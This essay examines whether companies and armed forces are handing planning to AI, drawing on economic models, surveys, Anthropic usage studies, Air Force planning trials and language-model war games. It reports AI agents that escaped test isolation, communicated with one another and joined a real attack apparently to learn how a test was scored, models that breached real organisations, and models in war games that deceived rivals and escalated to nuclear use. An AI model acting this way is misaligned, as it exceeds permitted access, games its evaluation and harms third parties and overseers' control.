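Companies will decide who plans before that experiment is done. They might hand planning to an AI because they expect better plans, because a rival has done it, or because the director no longer wants to read proposals. According to economic theory, they have a good reason to let AI work without constant supervision, and surveys suggest that many now do. It is harder to find out whether they also let AI choose the firm's goals.

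### What firms gain from AI that can work alone

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) modelled the difference between AI that can do a job and AI that can only advise the person doing it. In their model, each piece of work contains a problem, and nobody knows in advance how hard it will be. A person's knowledge *z*, between 0 and 1, is the share of problems she can solve alone. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each.

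People can work alone, or a firm can have an expert help several workers with the problems they can't solve. Each request for help takes a fraction *h* of the expert's time. If *z* is now the workers' knowledge, the number of workers *n* that she can support is given by

*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. They call the AI autonomous if its agents can take on work as well as answer questions, and non-autonomous if its agents can only answer questions. They assume that computing power is plentiful and people's time is scarce.

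Suppose the AI can solve half of all problems and *h* is 0.5. An expert can then support four agents. If she can solve nine problems in ten, she and the agents together produce 3.6 units. Renting the agents costs 2 units, because each could have produced half a unit without her. That leaves her with 1.6 units, compared with the 0.9 she would have produced alone.

If the AI can only advise, the expert can't use it this way. But a trainee who could solve only one problem in ten alone can now solve five in ten with its advice. The advice is free because there is more computing power than people can use.

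Ide and Talamàs prove that, in their model, total output is always higher with autonomous AI, since limiting AI to advice leaves some computing power idle. A rule against autonomous AI would reduce output and lower the earnings of the most knowledgeable people, but raise the earnings of the least knowledgeable. Senior staff, who usually have more say in what a firm buys, would therefore have a personal reason to oppose the rule. They might feel differently about an AI that could solve every problem, because the most knowledgeable people in the model lose in that case.

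The model covers only part of the choice between a human planner and an autonomous one. Its examples of work include drafting contracts and designing products, but Ide and Talamàs note that it does not explain where such opportunities come from. Somebody has already decided that the contract is worth drafting. The model also leaves out choices whose success becomes clear only two years later. If the product director writes the plan for the hearing-aid launch and gives every task in it to agents, her firm gets the full benefit of autonomous AI, as defined in the model. The model therefore gives firms a strong reason to delegate execution but none to delegate planning.

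It does suggest how each agent could come to receive less supervision. If the AI improves until it can solve nine problems in ten, an expert can support 20 agents instead of four, and each gets a twentieth of her attention. This is efficient as long as the agents ask for help when they need it.

### More agents, but little change in profits

In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 per cent of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

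The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit also stayed the same, at 37 per cent. Firms are unlikely to copy a rival's AI planner unless they can see that it is profitable, and so far they have trouble seeing that even for AI in general. But the figure counts even small effects, so it would not rise if firms that already benefited began to benefit more.

A small group, about 6 per cent of respondents, did attribute at least 5 per cent of their company's operating profit to AI and call its value significant. They were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business, and more likely to have decided when a person must check the AI's output. The group had only 92 members, and profitable firms may have more money to spend on agents, but the responses don't suggest that companies profit from AI by removing people.

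The survey can't show whether people or AI did the planning. It defined agents as systems able to plan and execute several steps of a workflow, which could mean planning how to fix a software fault or planning the company's next five years. In strategy and corporate finance, the most relevant functions, only about 5 per cent of respondents were scaling agents, and even they may have been using them to collect numbers for a budget that people then decided. Half of those who used AI in their work said it helped them make better decisions, which suggests that they were still making the decisions themselves.

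### Longer runs and shared decisions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give the company's programming agent, Claude Code. It tracks how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In autumn 2025, only one run in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, but it then fell somewhat. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds.

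The longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic infers that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people allowed them. If so, firms don't hand over work as soon as an AI can do it. But the inference rests partly on METR's time horizons, which can't be compared directly with how long an agent runs.

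Experience changed how people supervised the agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Instead of approving every step, they watched for moments when the work needed redirecting. The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer users a choice between approaches, much as it might offer the director several launch plans.

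A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked directly at who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It defines planning as deciding what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution as choosing which files to change or what code to write. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

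Claude therefore made nearly a third of the planning decisions, but these were plans for a single session, typically about four exchanges long. If the hearing-aid firm decided in March to build a phone app, that decision would probably not appear in a programmer's session in June. The study may therefore understate people's share of long-range planning. On the other hand, it excludes programs that run Claude with nobody present, which make up a substantial share of Claude's use. A Claude model also did the classifying, and an average over seven months can't show whether people's share is falling.

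Sessions in which Claude made most of the planning decisions had the longest chains of work, about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight where users kept control of execution. This fits the worry that the AI takes over more of the planning as its tasks get longer. But experts also delegated more work than novices, about 12 actions per instruction compared with about five. The study also found that experts succeeded more often, even among sessions doing similar work.

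Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more to it than people who chat with it. In 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of such business use as automation, compared with about half of use on its chat website. Someone at the business still had to decide what the software was for. On the website, the trend towards delegation briefly reversed, and by November 2025 Anthropic found that people were again working with Claude slightly more often than handing it whole tasks.

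### Who chooses the goal

Anthropic also measures how far AI has taken over the company's research, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

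At the top of the scale, an AI would identify a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic found no work at that level. It based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude models rate how automated each one was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent shows how quickly a company can delegate execution once it finds that agents can do the work. The zero at the top level is less informative about planning, because work counts as fully autonomous only if AI does everything. Work would not qualify if Claude chose the research direction and a person then approved the finished product.

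Anthropic's AI agents do too much work for people to control it mainly by reading it. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors examined their actions, and about 50 of the most worrying cases a week went to people for review. Researchers also supervise their own agents, but with so many running, much of the researchers' influence must come from the instructions they give at the start.

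Well-documented cases of an AI setting a company's budget, strategy or product direction are rare. The clearest are still Andon Labs' AI-run shops, which are experiments. Companies may be doing this more often than anyone reports, because they keep their strategies secret and chief executives have little to gain by announcing that an AI wrote them.

### The incidents of July 2026

Two failures that became public in July gave companies a reason to reconsider. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI paused part of its training, and in September Axios reported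 that a US senator had opened an inquiry.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The breaches happened because the tests had been set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic later stopped its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

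Nobody had asked the OpenAI agents to plan anything beyond a test, but they found their own way of pursuing that narrow task. A company that leaves long-range planning to humans could therefore still suffer this kind of failure.

Two surveys show a sharp change over that summer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports how companies that use autonomous agents answered VentureBeat's questions about letting the agents change live software.

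| | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some changes without human review, or are working towards it | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on AI purchases | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |

The timing fits, but Plumb warns that the data don't show what caused the change. Different people answered each time, all of them volunteers from VentureBeat's audience, and only 140 answered in August. They may also have been reacting to problems at their own companies. Among those whose companies test AI before release, 61 per cent had seen an agent or feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

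Other evidence suggests that companies are giving AI more autonomy. On 14 August, two weeks after disclosing its breaches, Anthropic changed the default on several Claude Code plans so that users no longer have to approve each action. An automated check now lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This could be safer than relying on a person who clicks "yes" out of habit, but it removes the person from most steps.

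*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, October 2026) reported that 70 per cent of 1,100 technology and security managers said their organisations let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This year-on-year comparison could hide a pause in August. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reported that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

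Companies' own failures seem to stop some projects. A survey of 202 large organisations, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, found that about 30 per cent of trials with agents had been abandoned or paused indefinitely. Security worries were a major factor in nearly half of those cases. The security company that commissioned the survey had an interest in the result.

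The July incidents may have made some companies more careful about live software, but they don't appear to have reversed the general trend. None of these surveys shows a company taking long-range planning back from an AI, which is unsurprising because few are known to have handed it over.

### Who answers for the plan

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Help Net Security that regulators and courts consistently hold an organisation responsible for the agents it deploys. In his view, responsibility never falls on the AI's vendor. That is probably too sweeping, since a contract may let the buyer recover some of its losses, but a firm would be unwise to assume it can pass the blame on. He thinks the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. He adds that financial regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already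 expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does.

Personal responsibility can lead a director to keep control of planning even when delegating it would be profitable. Suppose an AI's plan would earn the hearing-aid firm an extra $1 million but add a 2 per cent chance of a failure costing $30 million. On average, the firm would gain $400,000. The director's bonus might rise by $20,000, but she would lose a job worth $2 million to her if the plan failed, an expected loss of $40,000. She would reject the plan even though the firm's owners would want her to accept it.

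This protection depends on what other firms do. If most hearing-aid makers followed their AI's plans, people would more readily blame a director who overruled her AI and was wrong. She could also take responsibility without doing any planning, by signing whatever the AI proposed and accepting the risk, particularly if she expected to have changed jobs before the results came in.

Barak and Edelman expected boards to refuse a strategy they would have to follow blindly. They may be right about a strategy presented to the board as an AI's work. But Nandakumara says most boards don't ask who will be accountable for an agent before it goes live, so they could miss a gradual transfer of planning further down the company.

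Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* describes a September survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf. IBM, which sells AI and advice about managing it, commissioned the survey. Four in five executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, but only 40 per cent of those had changed their AI policy in response. Three-quarters expected AI agents to have some authority to make decisions by 2027.

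Businesses that buy agents provide some pressure in the other direction. Anthropic promised to email administrators on its largest business plans before making automatic approval their default. In VentureBeat's August survey, respondents most often named human review as the area of reliability spending that would grow fastest, although its lead was too small to be statistically meaningful. But these buyers want control over what an agent does to their systems, and they could have all of that control while letting an AI decide which products to develop.

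### Pressure to delegate the work

The evidence shows strong pressure on companies to delegate execution to AI, but only weak signs of pressure to delegate long-range planning. Large companies use more agents, experienced users approve fewer individual steps, and Anthropic lets Claude lead far more of its research than it did in February. People still appear to set the direction in each case, and the economic model explains why a firm can gain a great deal while people keep that role.

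This is encouraging for human planning, but it doesn't show that companies would resist a better planner. They may be keeping people in charge because people are still better at planning. AI's record in simulated businesses and research projects is still mixed, so most firms have had little reason to let it choose their strategy. The rapid growth in delegated research suggests that a company's caution can disappear within months once the AI is good enough, at least where the company can check the results quickly. That is much harder to do with a two-year launch.

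Planning could also pass to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over, as managers assign longer and longer tasks. Surveys that count agents or approvals would record this as AI carrying out more work, not as AI doing more planning. To detect the change, researchers would have to ask executives about their last large commitment, such as a new product or a change of supplier: who first proposed it, which alternatives a person had considered, and when anyone had last rejected the AI's recommendation.

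## Whether armed forces are handing planning to AI

Armed forces have more reason than companies to hurry, because an opponent can punish delay directly. If the hearing-aid firm's product director takes a week over a decision, she may lose some sales, but a naval commander who takes that long gives the enemy time to move missile launchers or sink the ships that were waiting for orders. The enemy is also working to make the commander's plan fail, so a plan that would have succeeded at first may be useless a few days later.

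Military rivals also know less about each other than companies do. A firm can buy a competitor's product and take it apart, but a general can't tell from the enemy's movements whether officers or an AI planned them. Each side may delegate planning to AI because it fears the other already has. In the 2013 race model, ignorance of rivals' capabilities made teams more careful, but the model didn't include the possibility that a rival was secretly breaking a promise.

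This pressure affects some planning decisions more than others. Suppose a commander must keep a strait open to shipping for six months. A ship's crew has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and navies have used automatic defences to do this for decades. The commander's staff has hours or days to work out options, called courses of action, for protecting the next convoy. Campaign strategy is the choice between spending the summer escorting convoys and attacking the missile sites on shore, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Automatic missile defence shows that armed forces will let a machine fire when people are too slow, but it is very weak evidence that they would let one choose the convoy route or the summer's strategy.

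### The Air Force's planning trials

The best public comparison of human and AI planners comes from three US Air Force trials in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with those of officers working without them. The Air Force said the tools in the first trial sped up planning sevenfold and made no more mistakes than people did.

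Major General Robert Claude described the second trial to reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Deb Henley, a public affairs writer, wrote the Air Force's own accounts of the second trial, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and the third, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

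| | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons | Plan a sequence of actions in a simulated battle |
| Human staff | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under one minute |
| Usable human plans | No figure given | 48% |
| Usable AI plans | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

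The general said that some of the AI's plans in the second trial would not have worked, while Henley said the software had been as accurate as people. Both could be right, since fewer than half of the human plans in the third trial were usable.

The third trial's figures overstate the software's advantage, because they compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people added closed airfields and delays by hand. One initially sceptical participant, a lieutenant, told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Even so, a commander would find it hard to refuse a tool that a team built in weeks and that produces twice the share of usable plans in a twentieth of the time.

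The trials also show how the human share of planning could shrink while a person still makes the final decision. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If an officer needed two minutes to check each solution, checking 300 would take ten hours. Checking even ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write three. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose a sensor suited to the weather, so a quick look would miss many of them. In practice the officer would read the few plans that the software ranked highest, and the ranking would largely determine which plan was chosen.

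The second trial was closer to targeting than to planning, since the tools mainly matched weapons to targets that somebody had already picked. The third came closer to planning an operation, with problems that included moving aircraft to other bases and finding a bomber's route and the refuelling and jamming it would need. But the commander's aim was fixed before the software started, and the battle soon showed whether a plan worked. Neither trial used AI for questions like whether to escort convoys or attack the missile sites.

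Speed is also worth much less on longer operations. By the delay formula, a staff that plans in 19 minutes is 2.6 times slower than a tool that plans in one minute if each plan lasts ten minutes, but only 5 per cent slower if each plan lasts six hours. Saving 18 minutes on a six-month strategy would give a campaign planner no noticeable advantage over the enemy.

In an army, the staff drafts several courses of action, and the commander selects one and changes it. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) kept this arrangement in *COA-GPT*, a planning system they built around a language model at the US Army's research laboratory. The commander describes the mission in words and images, and the system returns courses of action for approval. Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a military version of the video game StarCraft II, against an expert human and other kinds of AI. A system like this replaces the staff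 first and leaves the commander to choose among drafted plans, roughly as the product director did with the six launch plans.

### Language models in war games

War games come closer to strategy, because players must decide what they want from a crisis as well as how to move their forces. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advised the US president over two moves. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game.

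The game had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models therefore resembled the experts less, but this doesn't show that they are worse strategists, because the researchers designed the game to have no best action. It measures a planner's tendencies, not the quality of its plans.

Some of the differences would still worry a commander. The president's priorities in the briefing were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included these priorities. Describing every simulated adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated advisers also hardly ever argued with one another, although planning staffs exist partly to find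 flaws in a plan before it is carried out.

These models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, some lasting 40 turns. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next action, announced its own intended action, and then chose one that could differ from the announcement. This is planning over many steps against an opponent trying to defeat the plan.

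GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. In crises with no time limit, it was restrained and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But a military staff that tested the model without time pressure could have judged it safe and then relied on it in a crisis, when time would be short.

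The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any of them. Nuclear threats appeared in every game, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in more than half of its games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents turned a severe nuclear action into the most severe one. No people played, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have been calmer under the same deadlines.

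Advice is also hard to use if it changes each time somebody asks. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, asking every question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model's five answers all matched only 43 per cent of the time. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. For three of the models, that share rose when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

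A multiple-choice question is very different from a campaign plan, and two experts can also disagree about a crisis. But a commander who consults both experts can see that they disagree, while one who asks a model once gets a single confident recommendation and can't see that another run would have produced a different one. Asking the model five times and treating disagreement as a warning would take little effort and give some of the benefit of a staff whose members disagree openly.

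### American and Chinese policy

The clearest official pressure to use AI in planning comes from the artificial intelligence strategy that the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, adopted on 9 January. One of the seven urgent projects it set up, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so the project is meant to cover everything from the slowest military decisions to some of the fastest.

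The Secretary of War made the competitive argument bluntly, telling commanders that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also warned that exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed. Officials must report every month on how fast the main projects deploy AI and how fast operations run. A commander who left planning to people would look slow on these measures, and the strategy includes no measure of how much judgement people contribute.

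The department has since described a narrower use of agents. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, it announced that the agents would search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They don't select or strike targets by themselves, and commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The announcement doesn't mention campaign planning. The January strategy is therefore good evidence of what the department wants, but it isn't good evidence that agents are already planning campaigns.

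Doctrine on targeting is moving further. The Pentagon revised it in April but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw the document and described it in a June story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the document, the Pentagon expects a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, though it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The competitive argument for removing people is stronger for targeting than for long-range planning, because targeting decisions are made faster.

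Reports from combat add little about planning. NDTV reported that it was unclear whether the new doctrine reflected lessons from the war with Iran. The department had agreed in May with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). American planners can therefore use such models for secret work, but any record of their questions and the advice they followed would also be secret.

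Directive 3000.09, often cited as the American rule that keeps humans in control, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Defense Department issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and doesn't forbid any particular weapon. An AI that recommends attacking the missile sites instead of escorting convoys is not a weapon system. A commander could adopt its six-month plan without reading the alternatives, have officers carefully approve each strike, and still comply with the directive.

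The rule is changing, but probably not in a way that would close this gap. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software connecting the kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more software under the rule, including some that proposes targets, but a tool that only writes campaign plans could still fall outside it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a law that would apply the human judgement requirement to military AI as well as autonomous weapons. The draft's wording still concerns responsibility for the use of force, so it might not settle who must choose the strategy that leads to force.

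Chinese military writers have made a similar argument about speed. The analyst Elsa Kania reported in 2017 that some of them expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people could no longer keep up with machine decisions. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an AI commander that researchers at China's National Defence University had built for large computer war games, because senior officers were seldom free to take part. It had the widest authority of the systems described here, since it made the top commander's decisions for a whole simulated operation, but the researchers confined it to the laboratory. The project shows that Chinese researchers can build such a system, but not that the army would trust it. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army, so it has a strong reason to keep a person it has chosen at the top.

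### Why commanders might keep the planning

Responsibility gives officers a reason to be cautious, as it does directors. According to the White House, the June memorandum keeps commanders accountable at every level. A commander who loses a fleet can't blame the software. Military personnel are also used to obeying a named person, and officers may be unwilling to risk their crews on a plan that nobody will defend in front of them. But a commander, like a director, can accept responsibility for a plan without having made it, and official measures that reward speed would encourage commanders to do so.

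A stronger reason is that an AI has little good evidence from which to learn how to plan a war. A company can learn from thousands of sales campaigns, but major wars are rare, no two are alike, and an army never sees how the strategies it rejected would have turned out. The Department of War counts its operational data from two decades of fighting among America's main advantages. Much of that fighting was against insurgents with no navy or air force, so the data may be very useful for finding a vehicle on a road but of little help in keeping a strait open against a major power.

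The enemy also has a strong incentive to make past data misleading. In one crisis in Payne's games, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini, the other player, predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the 19th turn, GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack. Gemini had read the record correctly, but the record was no longer a guide to what GPT-5.2 would do. A human planner can make the same mistake, but an army that runs copies of one AI in every headquarters could make it in all of them at once.

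Simulation is the obvious substitute for experience, and another of the department's seven projects is meant to improve it. Unlike a game of Go, a simulated war depends on guesses about how the enemy's leaders would react to events such as losing a port, and an AI trained on it would learn to defeat an enemy that behaves as guessed. A commander who has studied the other side for years may know where the guesses are wrong. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which America's European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack, but warns that such work depends on human insight into an adversary's intentions.

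Faster planning can also make both sides worse off. Suppose each exchange of moves in a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of causing an escalation that neither side wants. With three exchanges a day, the chance of at least one such escalation reaches 45 per cent after ten days. If AI planners raise the pace to 30 exchanges a day, it reaches that level on the first day. The leaders then have hours instead of days to notice the danger, call each other and stop. A better planner might lower the risk of each exchange, but that risk would have to fall tenfold to cancel the effect of the extra speed.

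Even a ruthless commander has a reason to keep some decisions slow, because a side that wins every exchange can still lose by starting a war it didn't intend. But a commander who fears a surprise attack may think that slowness is the greater danger. Neither side can be sure from testing that its AI won't start such a war. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), there is no method of verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation.

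States have sometimes agreed to leave a decision to humans. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment of this kind. The Biden-Xi agreement matters because the United States and China had the most to fear from each other's AI and agreed on little else at the time.

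It was also about the easiest limit to accept, because a president gains almost nothing by letting a machine order a nuclear attack and could lose everything. A commander who gives up AI planning for a conventional campaign, however, may lose the campaign. The statement provides no way to check compliance and covers only the last decision in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. If an AI had planned the preceding six months of operations in the strait, a president with full control of the nuclear decision could still face a choice between defeat and escalation that no person had planned.
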